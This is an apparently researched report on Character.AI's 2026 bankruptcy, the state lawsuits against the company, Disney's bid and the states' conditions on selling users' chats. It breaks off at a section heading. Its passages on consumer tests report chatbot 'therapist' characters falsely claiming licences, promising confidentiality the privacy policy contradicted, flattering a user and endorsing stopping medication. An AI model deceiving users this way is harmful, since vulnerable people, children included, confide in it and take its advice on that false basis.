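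General research does not settle the matter either. Hengesbach and Winters cite a study that associated heavier daily chatbot use with more loneliness and emotional dependence, but loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, noted that much of the evidence on people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies, and suggested that Congress fund longer studies.

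### State investigations and lawsuits

Texas opened an investigation of Character.AI in December 2024 under the state's child-privacy and data laws, and another in August 2025 into chatbots marketed as mental health tools. That month, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to Character Technologies and other AI companies demanding better protection for children, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. Forty-two attorneys general sent a second letter in December 2025. This group differed from the 42 who later opposed the sale. Massachusetts helped lead the December letter, according to the Connecticut Attorney General, but is not on Giella's list of the later coalition.

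Several states, including Illinois, began investigating the company after Garcia's suit. They identified "potential consumer protection and privacy violations", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). These were investigators' conclusions, and no court had ruled on them. The states negotiated with the company over changes but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny.

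Kentucky sued Character.AI and both of its founders on January 8, 2026, the day after news of the family settlements. It was the first state to bring a chatbot harm case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman accused the defendants of marketing a dangerous product as safe for children. He asked for a court order and civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each willful violation of the state's consumer protection law.

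Coleman's claims about data bear most directly on the sale. He alleged that the company had concealed how it collected and used children's data, and that it had used people's chats without their consent to fine-tune its language model, or train it further on selected examples. If Kentucky could prove this, a buyer of the AI models would get some of the benefit of those chats even if it never received them.

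Much of the Kentucky complaint repeats the families' lawsuits and press reports, so it adds little independent evidence about Sewell or Juliana. Some of it appears to come from the company's own files, including complaints users sent to its help center in 2025. The published copy leaves out most of those details, so the newest evidence is the hardest for outsiders to judge.

The company said it was reviewing the allegations and called user safety its "highest priority", according to LegalReader. It also said it had gone much further than the law required by ending open-ended chats for minors in the United States.

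Pennsylvania's case was about a character that posed as a doctor. An investigator for the state opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called Emilie, whose profile described it as a doctor of psychiatry, and wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character brought up depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked about its qualifications, it claimed to hold a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid medical license number. By mid-April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

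On May 1 the state's Board of Medicine asked a court to order the company to stop practicing medicine without a license. The petition relies on a single conversation, though the investigator verified his account subject to penalties for false statements. The board had less to prove than the families did, because Pennsylvania law allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. But it still had to persuade the court that a company practices medicine when its software claims to be a doctor.

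### What the company changed

Character Technologies announced new safety measures on the day Garcia sued. When a user typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm, a pop-up would direct them to a crisis line. The company also said it had adjusted its models to make minors less likely to encounter sensitive or suggestive content, and would notify users after an hour on the platform. In December 2024 it limited minors to characters that its staff had reviewed and stopped them from publishing their own.

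In March 2025 Character.AI introduced Parental Insights, which gave parents a summary of how long their child spent on the platform and with which characters. Kentucky's complaint cites reporting by Harrison Dupré that a child could avoid this by changing the email address on the account. The summary left out the content of the chats, so a parent could see that a child spent an hour a day with a "therapist" character but not what they discussed. A buyer of the archive could read the full conversations.

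On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors by November 25. It also began using what it called age assurance to identify minors who had claimed to be adults. Kentucky alleged that children could still get in by giving a false birthdate and that minors could still use Stories, a feature in which they set up a scene between characters. The state cited *60 Minutes* researchers who had logged in with a fake age after the announcement, but possibly before the change took full effect.

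Giella reports that the company outlined further measures in 2026, including closer monitoring of conversations and better access to support for users who mention self-harm. Monitoring could help someone in danger, but it also means the company examines chats that users may have thought were private.

### Tests of the "therapist" characters

Two consumer groups tested whether characters posing as therapists told users the truth about privacy. On June 10, 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other organizations sent a complaint to state attorneys general, state licensing boards and the FTC. The complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation*, covers Character.AI and a similar service from Meta.

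The testers chatted with Character.AI's most popular mental health character, which had more than 46 million interactions. It claimed two professional credentials, then said its code of ethics did not allow it to give a license number. When they asked about privacy, it replied, "Anything you share with me is confidential." The only exception it gave was for a subpoena or other legal process. But Character.AI's privacy policy let the company use chats to train models, develop products and market its services.

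The testers also created a "trauma therapist" and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. The character still claimed to have a North Carolina license and supplied a number, but a search of the state social work board's records did not find it. This suggests that the false claims did not come only from users who wrote misleading profiles. Unless a company trains or instructs it otherwise, a language model generates text that fits the conversation, whether or not it is true. When someone asks a therapist whether they are licensed or whether the conversation is confidential, the answer that fits is usually yes. The testers found that ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot from OpenAI, did not make such claims, so a company can evidently prevent them.

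In the second, more systematic test, Ellen Hengesbach of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America searched Character.AI for therapists and psychiatrists, and chose the four most-used general therapist characters and the most-used psychiatrist. The five characters had about 18.6 million interactions in total by January 14, 2026. One researcher, using a free account and the default model, had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. The researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with a psychiatrist and an antidepressant.

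The researcher asked each character, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five promised confidentiality. One therapist character wrote that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". The psychiatrist character made an exception for cases where someone was at risk of harm. A real psychiatrist might do the same, so the exception probably made the promise more convincing.

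Hengesbach and Winters also found that two of the five characters at first urged the user to consult a doctor about stopping the medication but later supported the plan. One of the two suggested setting the professional advice aside. All five flattered the user or agreed with complaints about the treatment.

The test was small and was not presented as a comprehensive review. Each conversation was run only once, although a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The invented user was looking for agreement, which may have made the characters more agreeable. The user was also an adult, so the test does not directly show what the characters told children.

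The finding on confidentiality is stronger than the others because it depends on one direct question and all five answers agreed. If such characters promised confidentiality only half the time, five promises in a row would happen by chance in about 3% of tests. The June complaint reported the same result with another character, but Winters worked on both, so they were not independent. Pennsylvania's investigator, who worked independently, got a false claim about a license but did not report asking about confidentiality.

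The company's best defense is that it warned users, but its warnings did not say that it would keep their conversations and could use them. Therapist characters opened with a notice that they were not real people or licensed professionals, but the notice disappeared once the conversation got going. A permanent line under the text box said to treat everything the character said as fiction. The company's rules also prohibited characters that offered medical advice, though the testers found them easily. These warnings might stop a careful adult from following medical advice, but a frightened 15-year-old might not conclude from the word "fiction" that the promise of confidentiality was also false. Whatever its legal weight, that promise gave people a reason to write things they might otherwise have kept to themselves.

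### Where the account figures come from

The account figures that the states used against the sale come from Kentucky's lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny, the states cited Kentucky's complaint to the bankruptcy court in October 2026 and wrote that, by the company's records, people in the United States had opened more than 21.6 million accounts by March 13, 2025, and had declared an age under 18 on more than 2.1 million of them. In the published copy of the complaint, one paragraph is blank after the words "As of March 2025", and at least some of the figures were probably there. The public therefore has them at third hand, without the company's explanation of how it counted.

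Just under one account in ten belonged to a minor by declared age, which is the birthdate the user typed at sign-up. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) used this figure as a count of minors' accounts, but it is closer to a minimum. Kentucky alleged that the company did not check ages at all until late 2025, and the states thought it likely that the company had filed a significant amount of minors' data as adult data. No one has published an estimate of how much. If one in twenty of the other 19.5 million accounts belonged to a child, there would be nearly a million more minors' accounts.

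The platform was open to users aged 13 and over, according to *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action on sexual and violent content in chats on children's accounts. Younger children therefore had a reason to lie about their age, but Kentucky alleged that the company's usage statistics had a category for children under 13.

Minors who were older than about 16 years and three months in March 2025 would be adults by mid-December 2026, but their accounts would still contain the chats they wrote as minors. A rule that sorts accounts by the holder's current age would treat those chats as an adult's. The figures also leave out accounts created after March 13, 2025, although minors could still have open-ended chats for another eight months.

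One teenager may have opened several accounts, and some users will have deleted theirs, which would reduce the number of children involved. False birthdates probably have a larger effect in the opposite direction, since lying about age was the easiest way around the limits on minors.

The 21.6 million figure is also hard to compare with the number of monthly users, because it is a running total of American accounts, while monthly users are the people worldwide who used the service in a given month. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* put monthly users at more than 20 million, a figure the Pennsylvania Department of State traced to a post on the company's blog. The chief executive's more recent figure, from October 2026 and given under oath, was about 12 million. The lower number may reflect a real decline, partly because minors had lost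 open-ended chats, or a different way of counting.

| Figure | What it counts | Where | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 21.6 million | Accounts created | United States | To March 13, 2025 | Company records, cited by Kentucky |
| More than 2.1 million | Those accounts with a declared age under 18 | United States | To March 13, 2025 | Company records, cited by Kentucky |
| More than 20 million | Monthly active users | Worldwide | Cited in January and May 2026 | Company blog |
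| About 12 million | Monthly active users | Worldwide | October 2026 | Chief executive's sworn declaration |
| About 163 million | Current and past users | Worldwide | 2026 | Company court filing |

Kentucky's complaint also states that over 180 million people visit the website each month. That is more than the company's count of everyone who has ever used the service, so the figure is probably the number of visits, not people. The number of accounts matters more to the sale than monthly activity, because the archive can include the chats of people who stopped using the service years ago.

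## The bankruptcy filing, Disney's bid and the dispute over bidding rules, October 12 to November 4, 2026

When Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, it listed Pennsylvania and Kentucky among its 20 largest unsecured creditors, presumably because both states had sued it. They therefore had a financial stake in the sale price as well as consumer laws to enforce. That helps explain why the states' first formal objection in the case was mostly about money and hardly about users' chats.

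### Why the company filed

The company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," in an October 13 court application quoted by Bot Mutiny. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the company estimated both its assets and its debts at $50 million to $100 million. Companies choose a broad range on the petition form, so these figures are rough, and the asset estimate is not a price anyone had offered.

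Computing was the largest cost, though it had fallen by about half since 2024. The company spent $13.8 million a month on it in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to the chief executive's declaration, as reported in Koebler's article and cited by Bot Mutiny. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Salaries and benefits cost about $2.5 million a month. Total costs in August were roughly $13 million to $14 million, which leaves around $4 million a month for everything else, including lawyers.

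The company had cut its computing bill partly by moving to cheaper chips. It had also stopped building its own language models from scratch and instead further trained open-weight models, which other developers publish for anyone to download. The change saved money but probably made the technology easier for competitors to copy, so the users and their chats became a larger part of what set the company apart.

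The lawsuits seem to matter more in explaining why nobody rescued the company. It hired an investment bank in August 2025 to find a buyer or new funding. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bank approached about 28 parties and got one proposal, which the company considered unworkable. The consistent feedback was that the product and its users were impressive but "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great." That overhang included the families' and states' cases and a September 2025 FTC order requiring Character Technologies and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots.

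This account comes from a declaration by Adam Dunayer of Houlihan Lokey, the bank that took over in September 2026. He was describing another bank's search, and he was trying to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough. Still, it would be odd for a company to exaggerate how few people wanted to buy it just before an auction.

### What Disney offered for $20 million

In September 2026, Character.AI was negotiating with two parties. One was Disney, which in 2025 had demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters without permission. On September 18, the two companies signed a preliminary deal that gave Disney a period of exclusive negotiation, and Disney paid part of the price in advance.

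Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual license to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News. The company and any buyer of its platform could also keep using the technology. The license covered nine patents and the code for training the chatbots, keeping them safe and running them, according to court papers described in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026). Disney would also buy certain legal claims from the company, which the estate could then no longer pursue for the benefit of creditors.

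No user data was included. The accounts, chats, app, brand and finished AI models stayed in the estate for someone else to buy. If nobody did, the app was likely to shut down.

Disney planned to spend far more on the company's employees than on its technology. The preliminary deal allowed it to hire up to six key employees, including the chief executive, and required it to offer jobs to at least 60 others. By the time of the filing, 66 of the company's 86 employees had left for Disney. Disney estimated their pay at about $60 million a year, or roughly $923,000 each by Rijo's calculation, and set aside another $30 million to persuade them to stay. It estimated the total over three years at about $180 million. Three years' pay at the full rate would reach that figure without the $30 million, so Disney may have expected some employees to leave.

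The $180 million goes directly to the employees, so creditors have no claim on it. A company does not own its employees, and many of them might have left anyway, so the deal may be less bad for creditors than it looks, even though Disney was paying nine times as much for the staff as for the technology they had built. Creditors have a stronger complaint about the concessions the company made to ease the hiring, including its agreement to let Disney recruit the staff.

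The hiring also affected other potential bidders. A rival for the technology license would get the code without most of the people who understood it. A buyer of the platform would take over a service with about 12 million monthly users and about 20 remaining employees. The company and Disney had signed a transition services agreement, the usual way to keep a business running during a handover, but a new owner would eventually have to hire its own engineers.

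### The $21.7 million minimum

On October 13 the company asked the court to make Disney the stalking horse bidder and approve rules for the auction. Disney would receive a $700,000 break-up fee if it lost, and a rival for the license would have to bid at least $21.7 million.

Ten days later, 31 states and the District of Columbia filed a 27-page objection. They argued that the minimum would exclude bids better for creditors than Disney's (Rijo, 2026, *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney*).

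The $21.7 million includes Disney's $20 million price and the $700,000 fee. The remaining $1 million is probably a minimum increase, which auctions commonly require so that a rival must beat the first offer by a meaningful amount.

The states' argument depends on $5.5 million of Disney's advance payment, which they said Character.AI would keep no matter who won. If Disney won, the estate would end up with $20 million, including that $5.5 million. If a rival won, the estate would receive the rival's full price, keep the $5.5 million and pay Disney the $700,000 fee, leaving it with $4.8 million on top of the rival's bid. A rival therefore had to offer only $15.2 million to match Disney's $20 million.

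| Winning bid | Depends on this bidder winning | Disney's money kept either way | Fee paid to Disney | Total for the estate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney, $20 million | $14.5 million | $5.5 million | None | $20 million |
| Rival, $15.2 million | $15.2 million | $5.5 million | $0.7 million | $20 million |
| Rival, $18 million | $18 million | $5.5 million | $0.7 million | $22.8 million |
| Rival, $21.7 million | $21.7 million | $5.5 million | $0.7 million | $26.5 million |

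The company's bidding rules treated all of Disney's $20 million as money the estate would lose if another bidder won, although the estate already had $5.5 million of it and would keep that amount either way. As a result, the lowest bid the rules allowed would have left the estate $6.5 million better off than Disney's did. An $18 million bid was too low to qualify, even though it would have brought creditors $2.8 million more than Disney's.

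According to Dunayer's declaration, Disney's advance payment was $7.5 million, $2 million more than the states' figure. The simplest explanation is that Disney could get $2 million back if it lost. If the estate could keep all $7.5 million, the break-even bid would be even lower, at $13.2 million, and the states' argument would be stronger.

The calculation is sound as far as cash goes, but it leaves out the risk that a rival bidder would fail to close the deal, and any services Disney would stop providing if it lost. It also doesn't show that anyone wanted to bid between $15.2 million and $21.7 million. After Disney had hired most of the staff, there may have been no such bidder, whatever the minimum bid was.

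The fee was 3.5% of Disney's $20 million price but 4.8% of the $14.5 million still at stake. Under the Delaware test, a fee must be necessary, which is harder to show for a bidder that has already hired the employees it wanted and paid part of the price.

### What Disney would keep if it lost

The states also objected to releases (promises not to sue) that the company had given its former chief executive and Disney before the bankruptcy. They argued that approving the auction rules would quietly confirm these releases. They did not ask the judge to undo the earlier agreements, only "not [to] use a bidding procedures order to bless them." They also wanted a smaller fee and, for rival bidders, more time and better access to information.

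A release in a bankruptcy can give up valuable claims. A debtor can sometimes recover property it transferred for too little in the two years before it filed, and it can sue former managers who failed in their duties to the company. Any money it wins goes to creditors. If the company had a good claim over how its staff and technology went to Disney, a release could end that claim before anyone had investigated it. The states could object to the release without proving that such a claim existed.

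On October 28 Alaska, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, South Dakota, Utah, Virginia and West Virginia joined the October 23 objection. All eight states had signed an earlier notice setting conditions for any buyer of user data, but they did not explain why they had not signed the objection at first. They were blunter than the first group, calling Disney's bid "nothing more than a veiled attempt to buy releases" (Rijo, 2026, *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*). They argued that even if another bidder won the auction, Disney would still have the employees, the legal protections and a $700,000 fee.

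That overstates it, since Disney would lose the license and the right to use the code its new employees had written under it. It would also lose $5.5 million, or $4.8 million after the fee. But the states were right that losing the auction would hurt Disney much less than an ordinary stalking horse bidder, which usually gets nothing except its fee.

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia now supported the objection. Florida joined separately, and the U.S. Trustee filed its own objection, which the coalition also joined. The company had no official creditors' committee when it filed for bankruptcy, and the states were making the kind of argument such a committee would normally make.

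### The company's answer

Character Technologies replied to the objections on October 27, and Disney joined the reply. The company had already argued for a quick sale in its October 13 motion, citing its "limited liquidity and substantial monthly cash burn." At the August rate of loss, each additional week would have cost the estate about $2 million, almost three times the fee the states were contesting. The rate had probably fallen because most of the staff had left, but a long auction could still have used up the extra money from a higher bid.

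The company also relied on Dunayer's account of the earlier search. If about 28 parties had already looked at the business and only one had made a proposal, a few more weeks were unlikely to produce many bidders. The company had also been free to seek other offers since its exclusive period with Disney ended.

The earlier search is only a rough guide to demand in an auction, though. Those 28 parties said they stayed away because of the company's lawsuits, but a buyer in a Section 363 sale can usually avoid taking on most old claims. Some parties that turned down the company in 2025 might have been interested in its assets a year later, and they would have needed time to reconsider.

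### The October 30 hearing and the November 4 order

Judge Brendan Shannon heard the dispute on October 30. He indicated that he would overrule the objections from the states and the U.S. Trustee and approve the rules if the company made certain revisions, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). The company then circulated a new version. Florida continued to object, while the other objectors accepted the wording but did not necessarily agree with the result.

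Shannon entered the order on November 4. Disney remained the stalking horse bidder and kept its $700,000 fee, and a rival for the license still had to offer at least $21.7 million. The states won no change to either amount, and the order barred them from raising the same objections to the bidding process again.

The company had proposed a bid deadline of November 20, an auction on November 23 and a sale hearing on November 24. The order moved the bid deadline to noon on November 24, the auction to December 1, and the hearing to December 3 and 4. Bidders gained only four days to prepare their offers, but the company got a week instead of a weekend to compare them before the auction. Disney's deal still had to close by December 17, which left little room for further delay.

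The company also removed a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale, Rijo reports. Consent is one of the grounds on which a debtor can sell property free of someone else's interest in it. Under the original wording, a creditor who missed the notice or did not understand it could have given up that interest by doing nothing. The company did not identify which revisions the judge had requested, so it is unclear whether this was one of them.

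Objections to the sale itself were due on November 18 at 4 p.m., six days before bids were due. Anyone worried about what a buyer might do with the chats therefore had to object without knowing who all the bidders were. The order allowed further objections after the auction only on limited grounds.

The releases were still undecided. If Disney won, the company planned to ask the judge at the sale hearing to approve them, along with the license and the advance payment, as parts of "a single, interrelated, and integrated transaction," according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. Bundling them made the parts of the deal harder to separate. In November, the states objected to Disney's license.

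The order also let the company choose additional stalking horse bidders for the assets Disney did not want, including the accounts and chats. By November 6 the company had a 48-page form contract for those assets, with the price left blank. The buyer would take them without the usual promises about their condition, and the form included none of the states' conditions on user data, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

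## The conditions states set for any buyer of user data, October 14 to November 6, 2026

The states set those conditions on October 14, three weeks before the company filed its form contract. At a hearing that day, the company's lawyer, Erin Fay, said no buyer had yet made an offer for the user data or the chatbot business, according to Radar Digital's *Character.AI* (2026).

### What the notice did

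The states put the terms in a Notice of Interest and Reservation of Rights. A party files a notice of interest to tell the court and everyone else in a case that it has a stake in the outcome and intends to protect it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining notice of interest*, points out that neither the Bankruptcy Code nor the bankruptcy rules define the term, and that the filer asks for nothing. The judge therefore had nothing to grant or deny, and the nine conditions bound nobody. The filing served as a warning, since the company could see which objections were likely to come and bidders could see what conditions a court might later attach to the assets.

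The states reserved the right to object to a sale, the bidding procedures or a reorganization plan, to ask for a consumer privacy ombudsman, and to bring enforcement actions. Nine days later, they objected to the bidding procedures.

In their notice, the states wrote only that they were acting "out of an abundance of caution" and wanted everyone to know which issues a sale would have to address. Some public accounts, including the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), made the notice sound stronger than it was. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) described the coalition as asking the court to require protections.

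The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia joined the notice. Rijo reports that Abigail Rushing Ryan, bankruptcy counsel at the National Association of Attorneys General, signed for 36 of the 40. New York's attorney general published the notice, and *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, summarized it. The coalition included Republicans and Democrats. Texas and Florida did not join, although Texas had opened two investigations of the company.

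The notice was 28 pages long, and its exhibits brought the filing to more than 300 pages. The exhibits were Kentucky's complaint, the Pennsylvania medical board's petition and the Texas families' lawsuit, so most of the filing was allegations that were already public. The states said they filed so early partly because of "the speed at which bankruptcy cases progress." The company was then proposing a sale hearing on November 24, less than six weeks away.

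### What the states said was wrong

The states told the court that their investigations had found possible violations, including characters posing as licensed professionals and minors encountering sexual content, violence and self-harm. The possible violations also included the company misrepresenting how safe the product was, checking ages poorly and failing to comply with state privacy laws. Minnesota added in its announcement that chatbots had encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents.

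The states also cited tests by outside groups. In one, accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 had 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of simulated use, according to Radar Digital. That is about one every four and a half minutes. The figure shows that harmful replies were easy to get, but it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary child would see, because testers tend to steer conversations toward harm.

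Jones notes that, on privacy, the states quoted a therapist character's promise that whatever the user shared would stay between the two of them. The promise came from the consumer groups' test earlier in the year. It became relevant to the bankruptcy because a sale would give the conversation to yet another company.

The states also worried that protections the company had already introduced might not last. Its ban on open-ended chats for minors was voluntary and "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser," they wrote, as quoted by Bot Mutiny. A new owner trying to turn a profit would have a reason to consider lifting the ban. Several of the conditions would have required a buyer to keep protections the company had adopted voluntarily.

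### The nine conditions

| Condition | What it would require | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **Age checks** | Use more than the birthdate a user types in | Children getting adult access by lying about their age |
| **Limits on minors' chats** | Restrict open-ended conversations for users under 18 | Sexual or dangerous conversations, and emotional dependence on a character |
| **No fake professionals** | Remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers | Bad advice, and confessions made in the belief that a professional will keep them secret |
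| **Crisis safeguards** | Have a safe response ready when a user mentions suicide or self-harm | A character ignoring or encouraging someone in danger |
| **Privacy program** | Manage personal data under set rules and get consent before processing sensitive data | Use of health or sexual disclosures without the user's agreement |
| **Advertising opt-outs** | Apply an opt-out to the user's whole account | Targeted ads reaching someone who opted out on a different device |
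| **Limits on using chats** | Use chats for AI training or advertising only as users and parents validly agreed | Private disclosures ending up in an AI model or an advertising profile |
| **Deletion before a sale** | Let all users delete their data before it changes hands | Chats going to a company the user never chose |
| **Honest claims** | Stop misleading people about safety and about whether characters are human | Parents and children trusting the product too much |

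A buyer would also have had to keep users' existing privacy choices, according to Radar Digital. Otherwise, the new owner could have turned targeted advertising back on for users who had opted out.

None of the nine conditions would have kept minors' chats out of the sale. A child's conversations would have gone to the buyer unless someone deleted them first, and a child who had stopped using the app might never have heard about the deadline for deleting them. The terms announced in December go further than the states' October conditions by excluding under-18 accounts.

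### What a new owner would have to do anyway

A buyer that agreed to none of these conditions and took the platform free of the company's old debts would still have to follow consumer protection law from the first day.

The ban on misleading claims adds the least, because every state already prohibits deceptive business practices. The ban on fake professionals also has a basis in existing law, but a less certain one. If Pennsylvania's medical board lost its case over the character Emilie, a condition in a sale order would impose a restriction that the state's licensing law did not.

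New York already requires companies that offer AI companions to take reasonable steps to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts, and to remind users periodically that they are talking to AI, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy*. A buyer that built these features for New York could enable them everywhere at little extra cost. The condition on crisis safeguards would mainly help users in states without such a law.

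Much the same is true of the privacy program and the advertising opt-outs. Many states, though not all of those in the coalition, have general privacy laws that let residents delete their data and refuse targeted advertising. Most of those laws also require consent before a company processes sensitive data. The states also wanted opt-outs to apply "at the account level rather than device by device." Someone who opts out on a phone probably assumes the choice covers a laptop too, so this condition goes little beyond what users would expect.

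The condition on training is harder to compare with existing law. Kentucky alleges in its lawsuit that "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune a model is a deceptive practice, according to a summary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary. If Kentucky is right, the condition mostly restates the law, but no court has ruled on the question. Jones writes that the company states in its documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company told the bankruptcy court that users in the United Kingdom and the European Union could opt out. Americans had no such option, so a real consent requirement would be a change for them.

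The states wanted to bar training "beyond the uses to which consumers and parents validly consented," and how much that would change depends on the word "validly." A buyer could argue that everyone who accepted the privacy policy had consented to training. The states could answer that a 14-year-old's click on a policy is not valid consent, or that nobody validly consents after a chatbot has promised confidentiality. The October wording does not settle this, so a judge who copied it into an order would probably have to decide the question later.

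The condition also came too late for models the company had already trained. A model can retain some of the personal information in its training data, as Jones points out, so deleting a conversation may not remove every trace of it. The states first asked in November that those models be excluded from the sale.

### Where the states went further

The age-check condition goes beyond much of current law. The attorneys general, including California's, asked for methods "that do not rely solely on self-declared birthdates." Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, operating systems will pass an age range to apps, and apps must generally treat it as the main indicator of a user's age. That range is based entirely on what the account holder enters, so a buyer could follow the California law and still not meet the states' condition.

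It is unclear how thoroughly a buyer would have to check users' ages. The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, concludes that no single age signal is enough. That supports the states' refusal to rely on birthdates, but it also means a buyer could not rely on a face scan alone. The report adds that minors have more reason to get around an age check when it blocks something they want than when it only gives them safer settings. This complicates the states' plan, because a buyer that set stricter limits on minors' chats would need better age checks.

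By the company's account, those limits also went beyond what the law required.

Deletion before a sale is different because the seller has to do most of the work. Privacy laws often let people delete their data on request, but giving every user a chance to do so before a sale closes also requires someone to tell users about the sale, give them time to respond and process their requests. TTAM, the buyer of 23andMe, had agreed to little more than an email at least two days before closing.

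Texas had not signed the notice, but it had a law that could have gone further still. Its SCOPE Act bars digital services from sharing, disclosing or selling a minor's personal identifying information without a parent's permission, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office. Read literally, the act would require permission for the sale itself, not just a chance to delete the data. A company could try to avoid that requirement by moving the accounts into a subsidiary and selling the subsidiary, as 23andMe did.

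### What the conditions might cost

No one has published an estimate of what the conditions would cost, but the company's finances suggest where the money would come from.

Advertising made up nearly half of the company's revenue in August 2026. If many users opted out, a buyer could still show them ads, but untargeted ads usually sell for less. The company told the court that it did not share chat content for advertising. If that was true, a rule against using chats for ads would not reduce existing revenue, but it would rule out one of the more obvious ways for a buyer to increase it.

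A buyer that removed the fake therapists and doctors would lose some heavily used characters. Age checks would cost money to run and probably drive away some adults who did not want to prove their age to a chatbot company.

If deleting users' data delayed the sale, creditors would bear the cost. The company's losses had probably shrunk since August, but at the August rate, a 30-day pause would have used up most of the $10 million that Smirks and Pangs later offered for the platform. The company could have avoided most of the delay and its cost by contacting users in October and letting them delete their data while it looked for a buyer, instead of waiting for a sale hearing.

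Deletion would also leave the buyer with a smaller archive. Many 23andMe customers deleted their accounts during its bankruptcy, and the company still sold for far more than the opening bid. Character.AI had a much weaker business, though, and Rijo argues that costly conditions matter more when there are few potential buyers.

A clear set of rules might have made the platform easier to sell. The lawsuits and the regulators had already put off earlier buyers, and a bidder that knew what 40 attorneys general wanted could estimate the cost of complying. But the states reserved the right to bring enforcement actions, so a buyer that accepted all nine conditions could still have ended up in court over how it carried them out.

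### The form contract of November 5

The day after the court approved the bidding rules, the company filed a 48-page form contract for the assets Disney did not want. The contract had blanks for the buyer's name, the price, the deposit and the list of assets, Rijo reports. It contained none of the nine conditions.

A company trying to attract bidders has little reason to start with a template containing terms that might deter them. Still, the company's lawyers had known about the conditions for three weeks, and the form did deal with the attorneys general in another way. It excluded their statements, filings, objections and investigations from the definition of a "material adverse effect," a clause buyers commonly use to back out when something goes badly wrong with a business before closing. A buyer therefore could not use the clause to back out over a new state investigation.

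The buyer would also take the assets "as is," with almost no recourse after closing. The form therefore put much of the risk of state action on the buyer but did not specify how to avoid it. A careful bidder would have lowered its offer to cover that risk, so leaving out the conditions did not necessarily keep the price from falling.

The schedule made the form more important. The company had until November 14 to name a stalking horse bidder for these assets, and the designation would take effect without a hearing if nobody objected by the evening of November 18. A bidder that only filled in the form's blanks could have set the standard for later bidders.

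### How a sale order can add what a contract leaves out

The form contract did not decide what would happen to the chats, because the judge could still add conditions in the sale order. Sale orders usually state that they override the contract if the two conflict, so the judge could require the buyer to honor deletion requests even if the contract never mentioned them. The court that issued the order can enforce it, which is faster than each state bringing its own lawsuit.

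A judge can refuse to approve a sale but generally cannot make a buyer close on terms it never accepted. With few bidders and an exit date of December 17 in the form, a buyer's threat to walk away would have given it some leverage. The conditions in a sale order therefore tend to come from negotiation, as they did with RadioShack. The seller and buyer have a reason to negotiate because the judge can reject the sale.

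The October notice could not lead to such an order because the states had not asked for one. To get their conditions into the sale, they would have to object or reach a deal with the company. This became more urgent on November 16, when Smirks and Pangs signed a contract under which, according to Rijo, the promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed.

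## Whether Character.AI's privacy policy allowed the sale, October 27 to November 18, 2026

The attorneys general disputed the assumption behind the contract with Smirks and Pangs, that Character Technologies was free to hand over its users' chats. In *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI’s plan to auction users’ chats*, Constantin (2026) reports their charge that the company "promised users they would never sell" data.

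The sentence they quoted from the privacy policy is narrower than that: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." It is in the present tense and lacks the word "never," so it reads more like a description of the company's business than a commitment about the future. Toysmart's promise never to share customers' information left much less room for argument. Still, Smirks and Pangs was offering $10 million in cash, which is monetary consideration, for a package that included personal information.

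The states made this argument in their November 20 objection to the sale. By then the company, the U.S. Trustee and the states had been arguing about the privacy policy for more than three weeks, mostly over a different passage.

### The clause on business transfers

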